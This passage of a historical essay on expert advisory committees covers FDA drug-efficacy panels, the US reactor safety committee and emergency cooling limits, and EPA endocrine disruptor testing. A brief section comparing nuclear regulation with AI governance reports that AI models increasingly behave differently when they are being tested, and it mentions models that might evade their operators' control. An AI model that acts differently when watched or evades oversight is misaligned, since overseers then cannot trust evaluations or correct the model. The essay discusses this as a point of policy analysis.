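4. compare the drug with a placebo, another active treatment, no treatment, or the past course of the disease in similar patients;
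5. summarise the methods of analysis.

A senior official could waive criteria that did not suit a particular study. Doctors' experience could corroborate a controlled study but not replace one. The regulation set no minimum number of patients or size of benefit. The Delaware court called the criteria "minimal requirements for any valid objective study" and said that an investigator could meet every one and still produce a worthless result, for example by diagnosing patients badly.

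The definition of adequate testing thus had several contributors, and the panels' share was smaller than their prestige might suggest.

| Part of the standard | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Claims need "adequate and well-controlled" studies | Congress, 1962 |
| Ratings of individual drugs and claims | The panels |
| Fixed antibiotic combinations must do more than their ingredients used separately | The anti-infective panels, then the FDA |
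| The five criteria for a controlled study | FDA staff, 1969–70 |
| Experience alone does not count | FDA staff, 1969–70 |
| No hearing unless the company can identify a controlled study | FDA staff, 1969–70 |

The criteria followed what clinical scientists already regarded as good practice, and Freis wanted future trials to use similar criteria. The panels also wrote detailed standards for some kinds of drug. The final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes statements on how to evaluate drugs for angina and nausea. But the panels had not relied only on controlled trials when they rated drugs, and the manufacturers used this against the FDA.

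### The industry's objections

The manufacturers' association challenged the September regulation because the FDA had put it into force without notice or a chance to comment. The Delaware court struck it down in January 1970. The FDA had argued that the regulation only explained what the 1962 law already required. The judge disagreed, citing the panels' guidelines and final report, which showed that members had relied on other kinds of evidence. FDA officials had also assured companies in 1963 and 1964 that well-documented clinical experience would count for older drugs. The judge concluded that the agency had narrowed the standard and should have consulted first.

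The FDA published a similar proposal in February, took comments and issued the final regulation in May. The association accepted the criteria as sound science for new drugs but wanted them to be guidelines. For older drugs it asked for a looser standard and more time to run trials. It also argued that there were too few trained investigators to retest thousands of familiar products, and that many clinicians had no interest in retesting them. The study's final report gave some support to the point about clinicians. In October 1970 the same court upheld the new regulation, finding that Congress had intended "no double standard" for old and new drugs.

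The companies had reason to complain of inconsistency. A panel might rate one old drug "effective" partly on its members' experience, while the maker of a poorly rated drug could not cite the experience of thousands of doctors in its defence. The angina trial supports the FDA's position by showing how easily thousands of doctors could be mistaken about the same drug for the same reason, but panel members could make that mistake too. A uniform rule would have required retesting drugs such as digitalis that hardly anyone doubted, taking resources from trials of drugs whose value was in question.

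### Upjohn and Hynson

The Sixth Circuit ruled against Upjohn early in 1970. It held that the 1962 standard applied to drugs already on the market, and that commercial success and wide use alone could not meet it. The law allowed the FDA to withdraw an old approval only on the basis of new information, and Upjohn argued that there was none. The judges found that the unanimous opinion of thirty experts was new information, as were some later documents in the record. The panels' advice was not binding, but it helped give the FDA legal grounds to reopen a decision it had made in 1956.

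Upjohn also wanted a hearing at which it could cross-examine the panel members. The court held that a company must first show that it has adequate and well-controlled studies to present, because questioning witnesses could not make 54 inadequate documents adequate. Upjohn then had to stop selling Panalba in the United States, about fourteen months after the FDA's first notice.

A smaller company, Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, tested how far this rule went. Its drug Lutrexin, which doctors used against premature labour, had been on sale since 1952. A panel rated it "possibly effective" but called the documentation inadequate. Hynson submitted several studies, which a former medical director of the FDA described as well controlled. The agency found faults in them, such as missing details about how the investigators chose patients, and withdrew its approval without a hearing. In *Hynson, Westcott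 & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit set that order aside. The court said such faults raised a question of fact for a hearing, where the investigators could explain what they had done.

The FDA took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning* (1973) the justices agreed that Hynson should have its hearing. They also upheld the FDA's definition of a well-controlled study and its power to refuse a hearing to a company that had no such study, so testimonials could no longer keep an old drug on the market.

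### Years of follow-up

The panels reviewed the drugs in about two years, but the FDA took much longer to act on their findings. It issued its conclusions product by product. Lutrexin's maker first learned in 1968 that the agency meant to withdraw the drug's approval, and five years later the Supreme Court had decided only that the company was entitled to a hearing. In 1974 the agency was still compiling an interim index to its published evaluations.

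The panels' rating "effective, but" left the FDA unsure what to do with the drugs that received it. In January 1971, about eighteen months after the study ended, the Academy wrote to the former panel chairmen to clarify the rating, and the archive holds re-evaluations from that year in eighteen fields of medicine. The Academy could do this because the panel members were still alive, willing and easy to find. The FDA later began using outside panels routinely, a practice that *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (Schwartz, 2016) traces to the Drug Efficacy Study.

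The panels and the regulation left companies choosing and paying the investigators who ran the trials. In August 1969 Senator Gaylord Nelson warned that drug firms naturally stressed the good results, and that many of the testers they hired wanted more contracts. Witnesses at the Senate's hearings discussed having an independent body run the trials, choose the investigators or oversee them. By 1979, according to Lemke, complaints that the FDA was too slow to approve new drugs had somewhat overshadowed these concerns about testing, which remained critical.

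## The reactor emergency cooling task force and the permanent reactor safety committee, 1966–2026

When the FDA could not work out what the drug panels had meant by "effective, but", the Academy had to write to their former chairmen because the panels had disbanded. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, had a standing committee of part-time specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The ACRS pushed the government into appointing a temporary panel on reactor accidents in 1966, criticized the panel's report in 1968, and was still writing letters in 1972 about the test standard that grew out of this episode.

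### How a core melts

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to heat water. The uranium sits in thousands of thin metal tubes whose walls, called cladding, are mostly zirconium. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat, so the fuel needs cooling long after shutdown.

If a reactor's largest cooling pipe breaks, the water rushes out and the fuel overheats. An emergency core cooling system should then spray or flood the core with fresh water. If that system fails, the core may melt through the steel vessel that holds it and then through the concrete floor of the containment building, the sealed outer shell that keeps radioactive material in. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would melt downward into the earth, as if toward China. Molten fuel could also break the containment by causing a steam or chemical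 explosion.

Until the mid-1960s reactor specialists believed that the containment would hold even if the core melted. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) traces how they lost that confidence. Walker, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had full access to the files of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the book often criticises. Reactors had grown quickly. The second unit at Indian Point, near New York City, would produce 916 megawatts, three times as much as the first. A bigger core gives off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match.

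### The right to object in public

Congress had given the AEC the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The agency had taken outside advice on reactor safety since 1947, at first from a committee under the physicist Edward Teller, who described it as about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), that committee merged with another in 1953 to form the ACRS, which gained its legal standing as a result of a dispute in 1956.

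In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor, the Fermi plant, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The ACRS told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of this advice, offered one to its oversight committee in Congress only in confidence, and approved construction by three votes to one.

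Congress replied in 1957 with a law that made the ACRS a statutory body and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill that the industry badly wanted. The committee could have up to 15 members, from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. It still could not refuse a licence, but the AEC could no longer hide the committee's objections.

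(The Fermi reactor did have an accident, in October 1966. Two pieces of zirconium came loose and blocked the coolant, and two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. The builders had installed the pieces as a safeguard against melting.)

### The letter of 1966

In November 1965 the ACRS published a letter warning that the steel vessel around a reactor core might conceivably burst. It thought this very unlikely but wanted better inspection and designs that could cope with a rupture. Manufacturers were annoyed. One industry representative complained, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," much as Kehoe had objected in 1925 to discarding a useful product on the basis of opinions. But the AEC's staff tightened the requirements for making and inspecting the vessels, and by 1968 the committee was satisfied with progress on both.

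The question of meltdown came up almost by accident the following summer, while the ACRS was reviewing a third reactor for the Dresden plant in Illinois. The reactor was identical to one the AEC had already approved, and Theos Thompson, a member, expected the committee to have "a very easy time" with it. But other members asked what a melted core would do, and neither the utility nor General Electric, which was to build the reactor, had a satisfactory answer. General Electric agreed to add a second means of flooding the core. Westinghouse, the manufacturer for Indian Point, proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel, though it did not regard the device as proven.

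The committee decided to approve both plants and send the AEC a strongly worded letter. The draft letter called for designers to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core if that cooling failed altogether. Both lines of work were to reach an advanced state within about two years.

On 8 September 1966 the AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. They feared that the public would misunderstand it, and opposition to the Indian Point reactor was already growing. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, offered to set up a task force instead. Some committee members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out. The committee gave way, partly because it thought the task force was a good idea and partly because it worried about looking hostile to the industry. So the AEC created the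 temporary task force partly to delay the standing committee's letter.

### Twelve men and a deadline of two months

The task force began work in October 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and a former member of the ACRS. Six of the other members came from the nuclear industry, and the other five, like Ergen, worked at national laboratories or research institutes funded by the AEC, which promoted the industry. Ergen told the ACRS in December that this composition might make the report too optimistic.

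The AEC asked for a report within about two months, but the task force took a year. Ergen and a minority of the members felt that many of the conclusions about emergency cooling were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered publishing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revise the text. The AEC then asked for its own changes, and the task force put more emphasis on how unlikely severe accidents were.

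The task force reported in October 1967 that if a pipe broke, emergency cooling failed and the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. No official source had admitted this in public before. The task force thought a melted core might penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days.

The task force concluded that the way to protect the public was to stop the core from melting. It judged that existing emergency cooling systems, if properly designed, deserved "sufficient reliance", and it asked for more research on them. It also wanted pipes, pumps and valves to meet standards as high as those for the reactor vessel, because poor design and bad welds had already caused leaks. The ACRS had also asked for designs that could survive a meltdown, but the task force recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on these until scientists understood molten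 cores better.

There was a reasonable case for these priorities. Engineers knew how to pump water but knew very little about how a hundred tons of molten fuel would behave, so a core catcher might have been expensive and still not worked. But the older approach had given the public two separate protections, because the containment would still hold if the cooling failed. Once the containment depended on the cooling, both could fail together, and the safety argument rested entirely on equipment that nobody had tested in a real accident.

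The task force did not write a complete test standard either. It identified melting as what to prevent but set no pass mark, and melting may have been the wrong thing to watch. It reasoned that fuel would not melt below the melting point of zirconium, about 3,600°F (2,000°C). But zirconium reacts with steam at much lower temperatures. The reaction produces more heat, gives off hydrogen that can burn or explode, and leaves the cladding brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter and collapse into a heap that water cannot get through, and the core may then melt even if the pumps work.

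The AEC released the report with a press notice that omitted its findings, and withdrew the report number that would have made it easier to order. Its regulatory staff mostly agreed with the conclusions but told the ACRS that the existing test data were not adequate to support the task force's confidence in emergency cooling. In February 1968 the ACRS wrote to Seaborg, praising the work but regretting that it contained so little on new designs. It again asked for a vigorous research programme on large-scale melting. The task force had finished its job by then, so only the ACRS, as a standing committee, could keep asking. According to Nuclear News, the two documents together led to some of the most important later research, including the first major study to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents.

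### Nine inches of core

The research that should have settled the matter was running late. At a test station in Idaho, the AEC was building a small reactor in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant and see whether emergency cooling worked. In 1967 the contractor expected to finish these tests in 1972, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect to begin the decisive ones until late 1974. The project slipped because the contractor managed it badly, the switch from studying meltdown to studying emergency cooling forced a redesign, and the AEC moved money to a new type of reactor that it was keener to develop. Reactor makers complained that results were coming too slowly to be useful, but they also thought much of the research was unnecessary because it concentrated on highly unlikely accidents. One of their spokesmen objected to simulating sudden complete pipe breaks "because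 things don't break that way".

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the new water out of the core, and about 90% of it left through the same break.

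The model was a poor copy of a power reactor because it had one cooling loop where a commercial plant had two to four, so the water had fewer ways of reaching the core. The result showed that engineers had missed something in the calculations they used to predict how real systems would perform, though it did not show that those systems would fail. The calculations were the main grounds for believing that the systems would work. One of the scientists involved said they felt fairly sure of being able to flood the core but could not put a number on the margin of safety.

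Oak Ridge researchers had meanwhile been heating fuel cladding. Manufacturers claimed it would not fail below 2,700°F. The researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that tubes might swell by more than 100% and block the flow of water, whereas industry tests had put the limit at 60%.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave the problem to an internal group under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the ACRS. Hanauer learned that engineers had already taken the nine-inch model apart to build a better one, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results to itself and told Congress only after two members of its oversight committee heard about them on a visit to Idaho.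 The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

### The interim criteria

On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC published interim acceptance criteria for emergency cooling, effective immediately. After the worst pipe break, the cladding had to stay below 2,300°F, no more than 1% of it could react with steam or water, and the system had to cool the cladding before it became brittle. In their calculations, companies had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing its coolant would be wasted, as it had been in Idaho. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power, by an estimated 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida and 2% at Indian Point.

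Reactor makers did not think the criteria unreasonable, and the ACRS generally approved of them as a stopgap. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. Congress was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, some regions were short of electricity, more than fifty plant applications were waiting, and President Nixon had just made nuclear power central to an energy plan. The agency wanted to calm the public but did not succeed.

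The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licences, objecting that the 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs used to predict a core's behaviour were inadequate. Some government scientists privately shared these doubts. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that the limit would not keep cladding from becoming brittle in all conditions. According to the Oak Ridge data, a tube held at 1,950°F for 35 minutes would already be brittle, although that temperature is far below the limit. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point announced that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant one.

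### The hearing and the final rule

The AEC then held a single national hearing on the criteria, from January 1972 into 1973, to avoid repeating the dispute at every plant. Manufacturers and utilities defended the interim criteria or asked for looser ones, while the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies cross-examined the AEC's witnesses. Researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho, along with members of the AEC's own regulatory staff, testified to doubts about the criteria and the computer models. Those doubts had until then mostly stayed inside the government. The ACRS took part by letter. The NRC's *ACRS 1972 Letter Reports* lists one on the interim criteria in January and another, filed under the hearing's docket number, in October.

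The AEC adopted its final rule at the end of 1973. Section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations kept the structure of the interim criteria but made them stricter.

| Quantity limited | Interim rule, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) | The reaction between zirconium and steam heats the core faster than water can cool it |
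| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No figure | 17% of the original thickness | Brittle tubes shatter |
| Total reaction in the core | 1% of the cladding | Hydrogen equal to 1% of what all the cladding round the fuel could produce | Hydrogen burns or explodes in the containment |

The temperature limit matters because zirconium reacts with steam faster when it is hot, and the reaction gives off heat. The 17% oxidation limit fills the gap Cottrell had pointed out. Oxidation builds up with time as well as temperature, so a tube that stays moderately hot for too long can exceed the limit without reaching 2,200°F. The first two limits protect the fuel and the third protects the building around it. The rule also required that the core keep a shape water could flow through and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needed it.

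All these limits apply to calculated results. No one would break the main pipe of a working power station as a test, so a plant passed if a computer model predicted that it would stay within the limits. The rule therefore specified how to do the calculation and required cautious assumptions. In 1988 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, let companies use more realistic models if the companies accounted for uncertainty and showed that the plant would very probably meet the limits. It did not change the three limits. The new rule gave companies room to run reactors at higher power, and regulators had to judge whether the models were good enough to justify it.

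Walker thought the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved solvable with time, money and effort. The Ergen task force had supplied the strategy, in a report that readers had to take on trust. The numbers came from laboratory work, regulators reconsidering their own views, and a hearing at which opponents could question the people who had done the experiments.

### The committee's later work

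The ACRS moved to the NRC with its legal duties intact and focused increasingly on plants already in operation. In 1980 it drafted the first trial version of numerical safety goals for nuclear power, and the NRC later based its policy on that draft. It also kept finding problems with emergency cooling. After a pipe break, pumps may have to reuse water from the containment floor, and screens are meant to catch the debris in it. The committee was the first to warn that chemical reactions in the water could help clog the screens, and that larger screens, the obvious remedy, might let more fibre through.

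By April 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had proposed a law to reduce the workload of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) by making some of its reviews discretionary. The ACRS wrote a letter about the proposal.

A much larger reduction came on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required and directed it to concentrate its licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running.

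The 1957 law set a floor. An agency can close most advisory panels or let their charters lapse, and the administration dismissed other standing advisers outright, but the president could not abolish the ACRS by order. The commissioners interpreted the minimum as two duties, reviewing new reactors and reviewing proposed safety standards. The committee's account of its July 2025 meeting, the ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025), sets out what this meant in practice:

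- It would no longer start reviews on its own initiative, review safety research, or review changes to existing licences, including renewals, unless the commissioners asked.
- It struck five licence renewals from its calendar. One was for Dresden, where the argument about meltdown had begun.
- It also dropped a planned briefing on the NRC's work on artificial intelligence, several draft guides and a review of new digital controls at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania.
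- It kept the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, increases in reactor power that used new methods, and naval reactors when asked.

The committee still reviewed new designs. That July it told the NRC that the company X-energy had a reasonable plan for predicting how much radioactive material its new gas-cooled reactor might release, but that models of one kind of fuel did not adequately describe the fuel the reactor would use. The committee had less time for such work, though, and condensed seven planned meetings on a proposed reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, into three.

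In November 2026 the NRC moved to write the committee's narrower role into its regulations (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 17 November (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026) and would take effect 75 days later, at the end of January 2027, unless the NRC received significant objections. In an investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) counted 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review and gave 17 December as the deadline for comments.

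### For and against the cut

The White House argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering the drawbacks of this caution. By its figures, the United States completed 133 of the civilian reactors it authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Other ways of making electricity carry risks too, including pollution. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the new rule would put the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and Greg Halnon, who chairs the ACRS, also supported it. Fifteen part-time experts have limited hours, and a plant that has run safely for forty years probably needs them less than a reactor of a kind nobody has built before. Republicans in Congress welcomed the wider set of nuclear orders as a way to carry out a bipartisan 2024 law to speed up licensing.

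Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has opposed the cut from the start. He told Government Executive, for its article *DOGE reorganization of nuclear regulator prompts concerns*, that the committee had recently added members to deal with new designs and would now have to lose some. At the July 2025 meeting he called the committee's review "the last bulwark" of independent reactor safety review in the country. He also objected to a less noticed change, saying that the NRC's staff had discussed draft safety rules with the committee in public for fifty years and would now do so in private. Congress had made the committee a statutory body in 1957 because the AEC had kept the committee's advice secret.

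The order gives no estimate of how much delay the committee caused, so it is hard to know how much time the cut will save. Lyman also doubted that faster licensing would produce many more reactors, because private investors were not offering the money.

The events of 1966 suggest a weakness in the new arrangement. Dresden's third reactor was a copy of one that the AEC had already approved, so a committee told to look for novelty would have had good reason to let it through quickly. The members raised meltdown because they were free to ask about a familiar design, and they kept pressing the issue through advice on research, which the committee may no longer review unasked. The ACRS can still ask the commissioners for permission to take up a subject outside its remit, but in 1966 the commissioners asked the committee to keep its letter to itself. Reactor safety was young then, and NRC staff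 now know far more about water-cooled plants, which is an argument for dropping the committee's reviews of their renewals. That argument is weaker for the new designs, on which the committee must now work faster.

The ACRS also has more rules to consider. Judging proposed safety standards is one of its two remaining duties, and Patel (2026) reported in July, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that the NRC had proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules.

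### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear power for models. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software used across the whole economy, changes much faster than reactors did, and is developed mainly by private companies, and that there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison remains useful, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. The works on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, and one of their proposals is that AI developers, like reactor owners, should have to show that their risks stay below limits fixed in advance.

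Regulators could set the emergency cooling limit at 2,200°F because they knew the chain of events they were trying to interrupt, from hot metal to brittle tubes to a collapsed core. Zirconium reacts with steam in the same way in every reactor that uses it, and that will not change. No comparable measurement is known for identifying an AI model that would help someone make a weapon or would evade its operators' control, and benchmark scores can lose their meaning within months. Unlike zirconium, AI models also increasingly behave differently when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

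Nuclear engineers could not melt a full-sized core to check their predictions, and AI testers face a similar difficulty because they cannot let a model carry out an attack. Both have to reason from small, artificial trials. In 1971 the industry and the AEC responded to bad test results from Idaho by objecting that the test model was unlike a real reactor. They were right, but the same objection applied to the small laboratory experiments on which the Ergen task force had based its confidence in emergency cooling. An AI developer that dismisses an alarming evaluation as unrealistic should be equally suspicious of a reassuring one from the same laboratory.

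## The endocrine disruptor testing committee, 1996–98

The Ergen task force left others to write the test standard for emergency cooling. Thirty years later, a committee advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on chemicals that interfere with hormones wrote its standard in great detail. The EPA adopted most of it within months, before anyone had shown that all the tests worked. The EPA didn't order a company to run them until eleven years later, and in 2026 it was still collecting hormone data on pesticides that Congress had told it to test in 1996.

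### Hormones and a two-year deadline

Hormones are substances that glands release into the blood to control processes elsewhere in the body, such as growth and reproduction. Many of them act in very small amounts by fitting into a receptor inside a cell. An endocrine disruptor is a chemical from outside the body that causes harm by altering this system.

In the 1990s, the evidence that chemicals disrupted hormones was stronger for animals than for people. A few parts per trillion of tributyltin in the water, for example, gave female dog whelks (a kind of sea snail) male features. In its *Proposed Statement of Policy*, the EPA (1998) accepted that high concentrations of some contaminants had harmed people, but was unsure whether the amounts in ordinary food and water did. It had little doubt that small hormonal disturbances before birth or in infancy could have lasting effects.

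In August 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which required the EPA to design a screening programme by August 1998, put it into operation by August 1999 and report on progress by August 2000. The programme had to determine whether any pesticide might act in people like the female hormone estrogen, or have other hormonal effects that the EPA chose to add. It also had to use "appropriate validated test systems", which did not exist for most of the chemicals and effects in question.

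### Thirty-five members and a call for disclosure

The EPA was already considering a committee when the Act passed, because people at a public meeting that May had urged it to involve everyone with a stake. It set up the Endocrine Disruptor Screening and Testing Advisory Committee, or EDSTAC, that October. According to EDSTAC (1998), professional facilitators spent four months choosing the members. EDSTAC's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening and Testing Advisory Committee Participant List* (1998) names 35 members and nine alternates.

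| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| EPA | 5 |
| Other federal agencies | 8 |
| State agencies | 3 |
| Industry | 8 |
| Environmental and public health groups | 5 |
| Research scientists | 4 |
| Water providers | 1 |
| Worker protection | 1 |

The industry members included a retired vice president of Dow and employees of Bayer, BASF, Exxon and Procter & Gamble. The members from environmental groups included Theo Colborn of the World Wildlife Fund and Gina Solomon of the Natural Resources Defense Council. Lynn Goldman, the EPA official in charge of pesticides and toxic substances, chaired the committee, so the agency was in effect helping to write the advice it would receive.

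Four work groups drafted the chapters, and the full committee discussed the drafts in public until it reached a consensus. At the organisational meeting on 31 October 1996, Rick Hind of Greenpeace said that members should volunteer information about their financial backing if they wanted the process to be transparent. The published membership list gives each member's post and employer, and one member's consultancy, but no research grants. In Houston the following February, a local campaigner objected to having chemical companies on the committee. According to EDSTAC's summary of public comments, some members replied firmly that there was no conflict of interest and that all the parties could talk to each other only in such a forum.

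Several members worked for companies whose products the programme would test, which was a conflict of interest by the definition in the first section. The better defence was that everyone could see the conflict, and that the eight industry members could not carry a consensus by themselves. But they could block one, as could the campaigners.

### From 87,000 chemicals to a verdict

The committee went well beyond the Act's minimum, which covered only estrogen and effects on people. It added androgens (male hormones), thyroid hormones and effects on wildlife. It also wanted the EPA to consider industrial chemicals, cosmetics, food additives and a few mixtures, such as the contaminants in breast milk. Laboratories could not test all of the roughly 87,000 candidates, so the committee designed a process that would put the most effort into the chemicals that looked most worrying.

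The committee's plan first sorted chemicals by existing evidence. The EPA could set aside 20,000 to 25,000 polymers, most of them molecules too large to enter the body's cells. A few hundred other chemicals already had enough data to go straight to the later stages. The EPA would have to rank the remaining 62,000 or so by how many people and animals encountered them and by any signs of harm. To help with the ranking, robots would run quick cell tests on all pesticides and on about 15,000 chemicals that manufacturers made in quantities above 10,000 pounds a year.

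High-ranking chemicals would enter Tier 1, a set of eight short tests that look for any interaction with the three hormone systems. Two check whether a chemical acts on estrogen or androgen receptors in cells, and one checks whether it stops minced testis tissue from making hormones. The other five use live animals. In one, technicians give female rats the chemical for three days and then weigh the uterus, which estrogen enlarges. Another tracks how tadpoles turn into frogs, a change that depends on thyroid hormone.

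EDSTAC wanted Tier 1 to err towards false positives, because a chemical it wrongly passed might never be tested again. A positive result only sent a chemical on to Tier 2 and was not a finding of harm.

Tier 2 consists of longer studies on mammals, birds, fish, amphibians and mysids, which are small shrimp-like crustaceans. The main mammal study follows two generations, so it includes exposure in the womb and can show whether the offspring are able to breed. Researchers test several doses to find out what harm the chemical does and at what doses. The EPA would then use the results to assess the hazard.

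A chemical leaves the programme when it enters what the committee called the "hold box". This happens if it appears harmless in the first sorting, in Tier 1 or in Tier 2, and a negative result in Tier 2 overrides a positive one in Tier 1. The committee expected the EPA to review these chemicals again as the science improved, so the hold box is not a permanent clearance.

### One fungicide, step by step

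A hypothetical golf-course fungicide is not used on food, so its maker has never had to run a two-generation study, and the EPA groups it with the chemicals that lack data. Automated cell tests show that it binds to the androgen receptor, and it also turns up in streams, so the EPA gives it high priority for Tier 1.

The uterus test shows no effect. In another Tier 1 test, castrated male rats receive testosterone for several days, and half also receive the fungicide. Testosterone makes the prostate grow, but the prostates of the rats on fungicide stay small. The fungicide apparently blocks the hormone, and a panel weighing all eight results would probably send the fungicide to Tier 2.

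There, rats receive the fungicide at three doses from before mating until their young have bred. Suppose male pups have malformed genitals at the two higher doses and look normal at the lowest. The EPA then has an effect and a dose at which it did not appear, and it can compare that dose with what golfers, groundskeepers and fish encounter. If the pups had been normal at every dose, and the other species unharmed, the fungicide would have gone into the hold box despite the shrunken prostates.

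The maker of a wheat fungicide would probably have run a two-generation study already, so the committee would let the fungicide skip Tier 1, but not the robotic screening. A company could also volunteer to go straight to Tier 2, provided it ran all five studies.

The committee left important gaps. It gave ten principles for weighing Tier 1 results but no score at which a chemical passes or fails. It did not agree on how many chemicals each round should cover or how long a round should last. According to EDSTAC's summary, none of the Tier 1 tests was yet fully validated, and the committee said the EPA must validate every test before using it.

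### The reviewers' objections

The EPA outlined the programme in August 1998, the same month as the committee's final report, and said it found agreement among such different people "compelling". It then asked two of its standing advisory bodies to check the science. Their joint subcommittee met in the spring of 1999 and published its findings that July in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of the EPA's Proposed Environmental Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (1999). Three of the subcommittee's 19 members worked for Zeneca, Dow AgroSciences and Exxon, and a fourth for a chemical industry institute.

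The reviewers accepted the two tiers and the wider scope. They called it crucial to include wildlife, since animals often show harm before people do. They also agreed that a negative Tier 2 result should be conclusive.

The reviewers were less happy with the tests. The robotic tests were not ready. A pilot study had run 61 chemicals through the estrogen and thyroid versions but only 16 through the androgen version. Tests on minced testis and ovary had caught only half of the chemicals known to stop hormone production. No Tier 1 test exposed animals in the womb, though EPA scientists had evidence that dibutyl phthalate, an industrial chemical, seriously damaged males exposed at that stage. The reviewers wanted a test of exposure in the womb to replace some of the others, but only after it had been validated. They were also unsure whether mysids had the three hormone systems that Tier 2 was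 supposed to study.

Validating a test includes measuring how often it gives a false positive, which requires chemicals known to be inactive. The reviewers had heard of only one generally accepted candidate, diethyl phthalate, and unpublished work was already casting doubt on it.

False alarms matter more when there are many tests. If each of the eight Tier 1 tests wrongly flagged 5% of inactive chemicals, and their errors were independent, at least one test would flag about a third of inactive chemicals (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). The EPA planned to weigh the eight results together instead of acting on any single one, which would reduce the problem. But without known error rates, its reviewers would have to guess how much weight to give each flag, and a wrong guess could lead to Tier 2 studies that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

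The subcommittee therefore told the EPA not to extend the programme to more chemicals until it had validated tests and clear criteria for decisions. It also complained that the plan included no pause to check whether it was working, and suggested that independent scientists review the results for the first 50 to 100 chemicals and drop the methods that had failed.

### Ten years late

The EPA's December 1998 notice included a timetable. The agency's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) gives the dates when events actually happened.

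| Step | Planned | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first chemicals | November 2000 | April 2009 |
| Finish validating Tier 1 | September 2001 | October 2009 |
| Issue the first test orders | December 2001 | October 2009 |

The EPA set up a subcommittee to advise on validation in October 2001, a month after the work was supposed to be finished. A new committee replaced it in 2004. Choosing the first chemicals was also slow. The EPA proposed a selection method in 2002, settled it in 2005, and published a draft list in 2007 and a final list of 67 chemicals, all pesticide ingredients, in 2009. It issued the test orders between 29 October 2009 and February 2010, ten years after the legal deadline for putting the programme into operation.

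More delays followed. The EPA published draft guidance on how to interpret Tier 1 results in November 2010, after companies had already received their test orders. In 2011 its Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, told it to set up management controls to get results sooner. The EPA published a second list, of 109 chemicals, in June 2013 and removed two of them the next year. In June 2015 it announced that automated cell tests and a computer model could replace some of the Tier 1 tests. These methods developed from the robotic tests that the reviewers had judged unready in 1999.

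That same month the EPA published Tier 1 results for 52 of the 67 chemicals on the first list. Twenty showed no sign of interacting with any of the three hormone systems. Another 14 showed some sign, but the EPA judged that it already knew enough to conclude that they posed no risk. The remaining 18 needed a closer look because of possible effects on the thyroid.

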